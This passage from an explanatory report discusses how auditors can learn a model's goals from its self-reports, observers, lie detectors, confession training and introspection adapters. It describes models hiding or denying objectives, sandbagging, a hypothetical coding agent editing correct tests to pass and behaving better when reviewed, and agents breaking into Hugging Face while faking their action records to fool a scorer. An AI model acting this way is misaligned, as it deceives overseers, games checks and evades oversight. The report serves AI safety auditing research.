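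Open-ended explanations improved much less. Only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got noticeably better at citing a hint when it had mattered, and its score rose from 0.59, near chance, to 0.68. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse. Developers would benefit most from training for open-ended explanations, because predicting the effect of an edit is useful only after someone has thought of the edit.

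In one setting, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigated itself, and the labels came from rerunning it on its own edited prompts. Its predictions still improved, so the gains do not depend on copying a stronger investigator's conclusions. But a model that investigates itself is still gathering evidence about its behaviour from outside, as any experimenter could.

As an earlier section described, a different model learned to predict these outcomes just as well from the same data. This conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who used the same two model families and found that self-trained models had an advantage on hints. The tasks differ because their explainers also had to say what the new answer would be, and knowing the target's answers helps with that. But their self-trained models were also better at predicting whether the answer would change at all, so the difference in tasks cannot fully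 explain the conflict.

A related method did show an advantage for shared weights. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. Researchers trained the observer on questions about what the assistant would do or had done, then tested it on behaviours the training had not targeted, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on code. The score is the chance that the observer rates a transcript with the behaviour above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

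| Who judges the assistant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given equivalent training, answering about itself | 0.877 |
| More capable outside model, not trained on this data | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, answering about itself | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers attribute the gap between the first and last rows to privileged access. But the outside models trained on the observer's data did worse than an outside model without that training, so they may be poor observers. The gap to the best outside model is only 0.08.

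Part of the training also rewards inference directly. Researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, then removed it and asked the observer to explain the reply, which it could only do from the text. Training on these examples alone scored 0.890, while training on an equal mix of these examples and predictions of future behaviour scored 0.904. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves open whether the observer introspects or has learned a good model of the assistant.

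### From checkable states to goals

Researchers can check which expert a router chose or whether removing a hint changes an answer, but they usually can't check a goal that arose in ordinary training. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way round this in 2023, while considering whether self-reports could help establish the moral status of AI systems. They accepted that such reports were unreliable, but suggested that training models on checkable questions about themselves might also improve their answers to questions that nobody can check.

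The proposal would work if its training taught a general skill of consulting internal states, rather than a separate method for each kind of question. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, the training questions mostly concern internal facts of the routing kind, along with trivia such as the model's name, while the test questions concern introspection proper. A model could therefore learn to answer the training questions without learning to introspect.

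Geiping's own models offer little support for transfer. In a test based on Binder and colleagues' work, the original model predicted its own behaviour correctly 41.3 per cent of the time, and the trained versions scored between 38.4 and 44.5 per cent. One trained version reported 20.6 per cent of injected concepts, compared with none for the original, but it also reported an injection in 34.9 per cent of trials without one. It had become more likely to report an injection, with no sign that it could tell whether one had occurred. In Tang and colleagues' models, the skill did not transfer even from one neuron to another.

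The same may be true of states that sound more like feelings. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected an activation pattern associated with pain, which changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where its answer formed. The model could learn to name this state without error. In the other tests, it reported the state more often than in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points. Having the information available was evidently not enough for the model to report it, and training a model to name one state may link only that state to its reports.

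Training on behaviour has transferred better. Predictions learned from real conversations helped with hints, and the observer could detect several kinds of misbehaviour it had not been specifically trained to detect. When researchers sampled new transcripts from the model after observer training, the model also gave better answers about itself in its ordinary assistant role, and its score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. These results are closer to what an auditor needs, but they concern behaviour that shows up in a transcript or in repeated runs.

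A goal might never show up there, and a goal trained into the weights may also affect the report. The coding agent could learn to describe its checkable behaviour accurately but still give a flattering stock answer about its goals, because no training example would contradict that answer. Models can sometimes state trained-in preferences without being trained to report them. Other researchers directly train models to admit hidden objectives. The observer's developers did not test it on models with hidden objectives. They warn that a misaligned assistant might compromise the observer, since the two share weights. They also recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

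## What can an auditor learn by asking a model about its goals?

An auditor can ask a model about its goals in a few seconds, but a false answer can arise in several ways, and its wording doesn't show which one produced it. Suppose training has taught the coding agent to make test suites pass by any means. A developer asks whether it has any aim besides writing correct code, and it replies, "No, I just want the code to work."

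The agent may lack access to its goal. In that case, the training that changed what it does when a test fails didn't affect its answer, which is a stock self-description. Or it may have access to the goal and deny it. It may also have inferred a plausible goal from the transcript. If it has only repaired functions in this session, any reader would say that it wants working code. An agent without the hidden goal would truthfully give the same reply.

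How much an answer should change an auditor's mind depends on a ratio:

odds of the goal after the answer = odds before × P(answer | goal) / P(answer | no goal)

All three failures make a denial more likely when the goal is present, and the formula shows only their combined effect. If agents with the goal deny it 95 per cent of the time and agents without it 99 per cent of the time, a denial multiplies the odds that an agent has the goal by 0.96, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. The auditor still needs to know which failure occurred, because each has a different remedy. For example, honesty training can't help an agent that has no access to its goal.

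*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the second failure. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained Qwen 3.6 27B to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model reasoned that the user was female and used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and told the user that it had no such information. An auditor who saw only the denial would think the model really didn't know.

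Clear cases of a model lying about its goals are rare. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some may have learned to produce a denial when asked, without believing it to be false.

### Confessions from a model with nothing to confess

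An appendix to *Did you lie?* shows how badly direct questions can work. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models (systems that score replies during training). The original model gave at least four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose to users.

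For eleven of the published questions, the correct answer was "yes" for the trained version and "no" for the original. The trained version said yes to three of them and the original to four, so on this small sample, a yes was slightly more likely from the model for which it was false. Both versions also said that they had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", so the adjective affected their answers more than the training did. The trained version then said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

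Cooney and colleagues interpret these results as poor introspection. The original model's false confessions support that interpretation, since it had nothing to conceal. The trained version's eight false denials are harder to interpret, because its developers had also trained it not to disclose its objective. It may have lacked access to the objective or learned to deny having it, and these answers don't show which.

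Newer models confess falsely much less often. When the researchers asked about four habits that none of the models had, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two recent Qwen models. An auditor should therefore measure the false-confession rate of the model being audited. A low rate alone doesn't show that the model's answers are reliable, because a model that denied every habit, including those it had, would also have a low rate.

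### Teaching a model to admit things

If a model has access to an objective but conceals it, training might make the model more likely to disclose it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) describe one such method, self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which it answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. None of the dialogues mentioned goals.

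Li and colleagues then gave the model a second objective in its system prompt, the instructions an operator writes before a conversation starts. In one task it tutored a user while trying to send them a suspicious link. The prompt told it to keep this objective confidential. After the task, which lasted 20 to 150 turns, they asked whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user. They scored the answers with

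F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of confessions that are true and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model confesses. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0. The fine-tuned version scored 0.98 and confessed falsely in at most 1 per cent of cases without a hidden objective. At those rates, a confession multiplies the odds by roughly 100. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Asking the model whether it was causing harm worked less well, partly because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

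The model achieved these impressive figures with the objective in its context the whole time, so it only had to repeat its instructions. The confessions also described what the prompt had told the model to do, whether or not the model had succeeded. The experiment shows that the training can overcome an instruction to conceal an objective. The company needs to know whether the coding agent can find a goal that exists only in its weights, and the experiment didn't test that.

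Another drawback of the method is that it trains the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by training GPT-4.1 on its own mistakes (on-policy) instead of on wrong answers it never gave (off-policy). On factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, the off-policy version got 48 per cent wrong and the on-policy version 11 per cent. The original model got 9 per cent wrong when tested again, presumably because its answers vary between attempts, so the on-policy training added few new mistakes.

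But the on-policy version was also much less honest in new situations. In one test, Chaurasia and colleagues put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn, told it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. They measured

discrimination = P(confesses | wrong answer) − P(confesses | right answer)

The off-policy version scored 48 points, while the on-policy version scored 5, no better than the original model. The gap was also large on questions about hidden objectives.

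One possible reason is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to admit them teaches it to disown sincere answers. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes that GPT-4.1 made only occasionally with ones it made most of the time. Training on either kind gave almost the same poor result, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. The study used one model and mostly one training run, so the size of the difference may not hold for other models or runs.

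A company could still use off-policy training on a copy of the coding agent that it keeps only for questioning. It should give the same training to a version known not to have the goal, because the training might produce confessions from both.

### One adapter for many models

Another approach trains models to describe habits that are in their weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own habit. In simplified form, the training minimised

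loss(*A*) = −average of log P(*bᵢ* | question; weights *M* + Δ*ᵢ* + *A*)

Here *M* is the original model, Δ*ᵢ* is the fine-tuning that produced habit *bᵢ*, and *A* is the adapter. This training changes only *A*. Since the same *A* has to produce different descriptions for different copies, it must use what each Δ*ᵢ* did to the model. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but invented ones.

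The main test was AuditBench, which has 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as flattery or a covert loyalty to a country. Their developers had trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

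The success rate does not measure how often the method reports a problem in a model that has none, since all 56 models had something to find and the agent always made ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are common. When they applied the adapter to the original model, it often reported habits from the adapter's training examples. Two models trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, reported something of the kind in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The rate over many answers was more informative, because it was higher for both sandbaggers than for any tested model that did not sandbag.

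The adapter was also better at revealing habits than the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama trained to exploit reward-model biases, like the one that had done poorly on the yes-or-no questions. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it. With the adapter, the model never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models, the objective that connected all the behaviours.

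In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé improved the training in *WaXup* without fine-tuning any more models. They averaged the weights of two copies with different habits and trained the adapter to describe both. This made it harder for the adapter to memorise the training copies. On AuditBench's 56 Qwen3-14B models, the share of answers that identified the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points. They also describe this as a 31 per cent improvement, which implies that the rate rose from about 15 to about 20 per cent. These are shares of single answers, so they are not comparable with the investigating agent's 59 per cent.

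The gain from adapters depended on how the developers had hidden the behaviour. It reached 7.3 points in one group of models but only 0.36 in the hardest group. The measure again covers only models with a hidden behaviour, so an increase does not mean false accusations became rarer.

### Introspection or an external decoder?

It is debatable whether a model with an adapter is introspecting. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed list of numbers in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Such a small addition can hardly contain descriptions of many different habits, so most of the information must come from the model.

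The adapter could also be a decoder, a tool built to translate a model's weights into text. Boëlle and colleagues treat it roughly this way, as something that takes a fine-tuned model's weights as input. Its reports also depend on its own training. When Shenoy and colleagues included many models with harmless habits in that training, the rate at which the adapter named AuditBench's misaligned behaviours fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, although the audited models had not changed. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the sense Binder and colleagues defined.

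This distinction may not matter to an auditor looking for leads. If the coding agent reports, with the adapter attached, that it changes correct tests, the auditor can check this by giving the agent tasks with correct tests. The distinction matters more when the auditor wants to judge whether the original agent was honest. An agent that describes its goal only with an adapter attached may have been unable to describe it without one, so its earlier denial was not necessarily a lie.

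Anthropic's natural language autoencoders raise a similar problem. One network turns an activation into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, an activation described as a belief about being tested might only indicate that a prompt looks artificial. Auditors can narrow down the possibilities with independent checks, such as changing the activation and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

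Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several, even if they detect something merely correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will let an auditor be, say, 95 per cent sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Only the weak hope looks realistic for now. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities worked well on models prompted to lie, but on 13 models trained to lie their typical balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

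### Establishing a motive without a confession

In July 2026, investigators had to work out why agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal solutions. That is natural to infer from the outline of events, and a model that read the same outline would probably have inferred it too.

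METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the roughly 700 attackers seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems. Many attackers had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, agents on a shared message board had found a way to calculate the flags, so they already had the answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, and they hoped that files on Hugging Face would show how to fool the scorer.

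The agents' other behaviour fits this motive. Some set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had finished, which could not help them and risked spoiling their own result. They also worked on ways to fake the record of their actions. Much of this effort makes sense only if the agents believed that a scorer read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up a scorer that did.

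The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They relied on conversations with nine researchers, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. An interview might have added little anyway. A new copy of the model would have had no record of the attack unless someone gave it a transcript, and then its answers could have come from reading the transcript. Reasoning written during the attack is better evidence because it could have influenced what the agents did next.

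That evidence has weaknesses too. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their results. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem to try to fake their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining agents, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warns that Sol's summaries may be too charitable.

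METR did not investigate how the motive arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Its findings explain this attack, but a claim about the model's general goals would need further tests.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Few auditors will have a thousand transcripts with the reasoning intact. More often, they will have to combine the kinds of evidence described earlier, each of which supports only certain conclusions.

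| Evidence | What an auditor can conclude | What an auditor cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Human confabulation | A sincere and fluent explanation can be false | That this model's explanation is false |
| Planted causes | The explanation left out something that changed the answer | Whether the model lacked access to the cause or concealed it |
| Foreign transcripts | The model can explain text it did not write, so a good explanation is no proof of authorship | That it explains its own text in the same way |
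| Observer baselines | Whether asking the model adds anything to what this observer can work out | That a tie rules out access, or that a lead proves introspection |
| Fresh-context reports | Training shaped the answer, if an untrained version answers differently | That the reported goal guides behaviour |
| Injection | A report can depend on activations that the text does not show | That the model can report an ordinary goal, or that its details are right |

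Models often fail to notice text that someone else has put in their turns, so an auditor should check the software's logs to find out who wrote a transcript. An auditor should also be cautious about the accuracy of fresh-context reports, since GPT-4o's reports of its trained-in preferences accounted for less than a third of the variation in those preferences.

### An audit of the coding agent

Suppose the company suspects that its latest round of training taught the coding agent to prioritize passing tests over writing correct code. The auditor asks the agent what it puts first when a test fails, 200 times in each of three situations. For comparison, the auditor asks the same question of the agent's version from before that training, and asks another company's model what it thinks the agent puts first. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of answers that say "getting the test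 to pass".

| What the context contains | Current agent | Earlier version | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 24% | 6% | 7% |
| The transcript in which the agent edited the test | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| A transcript of another agent carefully repairing a function | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the most useful. With no transcript to read, the current agent names the suspected goal 18 percentage points more often than its earlier version does, a gap far too large to be chance. Training has therefore changed what the agent says about itself, but the agent may have learned only to describe the goal, not to pursue it. Most of its answers still don't mention the goal.

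In the second row, the current agent sounds much more candid but does no better than a model that knows only the transcript, so its answer adds nothing to the auditor's own reading. Before making this comparison, the auditor should give all three models any hidden reasoning that the software kept. Otherwise, the agent might do better only because it had more to read.

The third row gives the results when the auditor swaps the transcript and presents the careful repair as the agent's own work. The current agent names the suspected goal in only 9 per cent of answers, and the 4-point difference from the earlier version could easily be chance. The agent's answers depend on what it appears to have done, so an auditor who had asked only at the end of a well-behaved session would have heard a reassuring denial.

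Next, the auditor checks behaviour by preparing 300 tasks in which the test is right and the function is wrong. Suppose the current agent changes the correct test in 36 per cent of them and the earlier version does so in 8 per cent. When the instructions say that a person will review every change to a test, the current agent's rate falls to 10 per cent. These results would establish the harmful habit even without any self-reports. They also show that the habit depends on whether the agent expects a review, which its self-reports did not mention.

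If the company gives the auditor access to the weights, the auditor can look for an activation pattern that appears before these edits and remove it. This should reduce the edits more than removing a control pattern of the same size does. If the agent also stops naming the goal in empty sessions, its reports and its edits probably depend on the same state. If only the edits change, the agent may have been repeating a description it learned separately.

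The agent might instead have denied the goal in every empty session. The auditor could then apply self-report fine-tuning to copies of the current agent and the earlier version and ask again. If only the current agent's copy admits the goal, it is more likely that the agent was concealing the goal when it denied it, although the extra training might also have made the goal easier to report. If neither copy admits the goal and the agent still changes more than a third of the correct tests, the auditor can report that habit, but not whether the agent can describe the goal behind it.
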